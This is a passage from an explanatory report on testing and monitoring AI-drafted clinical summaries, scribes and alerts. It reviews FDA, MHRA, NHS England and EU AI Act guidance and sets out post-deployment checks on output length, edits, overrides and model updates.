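Omitting an argument from a legal brief hurts the client, while extra length mostly burdens the court. A law firm can't accept even a 1% rise in forgotten arguments, and no affordable reader test can rule out one that small, so a lawyer has to check every draft against a list of the issues. Reader tests are still useful for comparing drafts that contain the same arguments. The firm could have former law clerks read the drafts under a time limit and see which version helps them find the strongest argument soonest.

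If an incident update leaves out the suspected cause, the next update can supply it half an hour later, but it can't undo 20 duplicate payments caused by a missing instruction or warning. The limit on missed facts should therefore apply to instructions and warnings, and the most useful measure of time is how long staff take to give a caller the right advice.

When testing alerts, the evaluator should mainly measure how often operators take the correct action before the deadline, because an operator who picks the right valve after the tank has overflowed has failed. The evaluator should send the alerts at realistic rates, including an alarm flood, and report missed emergencies separately from unnecessary actions.

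### What official guidance asks for

Regulators have begun to mention information overload, but the main American and English documents on clinical AI set no limit on length.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the clearest wording on information overload, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. The document explains when software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. One of four conditions is that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, without relying mainly on the software. The FDA recommends presenting that basis in a way that "promotes usability and avoids information overload", including by "prioritizing the most decision-relevant information and making additional detail available as appropriate". This is close to the layered design suggested earlier for alerts. Some developers may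 also need usability testing to show that they meet the condition.

The guidance is not binding, and this passage is about explaining a recommendation, so it doesn't directly cover every patient summary. The FDA also asks for a good deal of text: the intended use, the required inputs, how developers built and validated the software, and what is unknown about the patient. Much of this can go in the product's labelling, where it won't slow anyone down.

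Shortening the output won't stop the FDA from treating software for emergencies as a medical device, because the agency considers a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis for the advice. It also warns that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they have to act urgently.

In Britain, most AI scribes now fall outside device regulation. Under *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, software is not a medical device if, for example, it summarises a consultation or drafts a discharge summary for a clinician to review. The same software becomes a device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objected that this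 departs from earlier NHS guidance, which required suppliers to have a basic device registration to join the NHS's list.

This leaves more of the checking to hospitals. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) is a letter to hospital leaders that the head of the MHRA also signed. Under the letter, staff "remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving" whatever a scribe produces before anyone relies on it for care, and boards should consider the risk of automation bias, train staff to expect inaccuracies, and monitor risks and benefits. The letter doesn't mention the length of notes or the time staff need to review them, so a hospital could follow it and still give a clinician 30 seconds to approve two pages.

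The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which predates the letter, was more specific about evidence. Hospitals were to ask suppliers for the rate of "errors, omissions and other dysfunctions", and to collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. NHS England published a third version on the same day as the letter.

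The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a rule about length in Article 13, which requires the makers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use with "concise, complete, correct and clear information". This requirement does not cover the system's own output. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. Whether a summarising tool counts as high-risk depends on its purpose.

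### Monitoring after deployment

A reader test covers one version of a system at one time. Afterwards, an organisation can track three inexpensive measures, each with its own pitfalls.

Length is the easiest property to monitor, because software can count the words in every document. Suppose summaries average 150 words, with a standard deviation of 40. The average of a weekly sample of 200 would normally vary by only about 3 words, so a rise to 165 would stand out immediately. Few readers would notice or complain about an extra 15 words. The organisation should also track the longest 5% of documents separately.

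According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, researchers studying AI-drafted replies to patients commonly measure message length and edit distance, roughly the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final message. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies.

People may also edit less because they have stopped reading closely. Recording how long each draft stays open before approval can help show this, since someone who approves a 450-word note in 15 seconds hasn't read it all. A monthly audit of perhaps 50 approved documents against their sources is also useful. If edits fall while errors in approved documents rise, people are checking less carefully.

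For alerts, the equivalent measure is the share that people override, along with their reasons and what happened next. A sudden rise in overrides after a change in wording or thresholds is worth investigating, but a low override rate doesn't prove success, because people may be accepting bad advice.

Organisations should keep separate figures for each department, because an overall average could hide a hospital clinic whose letters had doubled in length. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) interviewed 45 people around a pilot in English general practices and hospitals for *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*. The two settings needed such different notes that templates were difficult to develop and validate. The scribes' notes were also sometimes generic, and reinforced a habit of writing defensively.

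The organisation should test again after any change to the model, the template or the hidden instructions, even if the supplier describes a new model as an improvement. It should keep a fixed set of a few hundred records and use them to compare the old and new versions on the before-and-after checklist. If the results are nearly identical, a small reader test may be enough. If the new version's output is noticeably longer or shorter, or puts critical facts in different places, the full test is worth repeating.

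Testers should compare each new version with the original baseline as well as with the version it replaces. Otherwise, three updates that each raise the rate of missed facts by 2 percentage points could each pass a 3-point limit on increases, while the rate rises from 5% to 11%.

None of this is possible if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone. NHS England advises hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". A hospital should ask for notice of each change, the name of the new model version, and the right to keep using the old one until it has finished testing.
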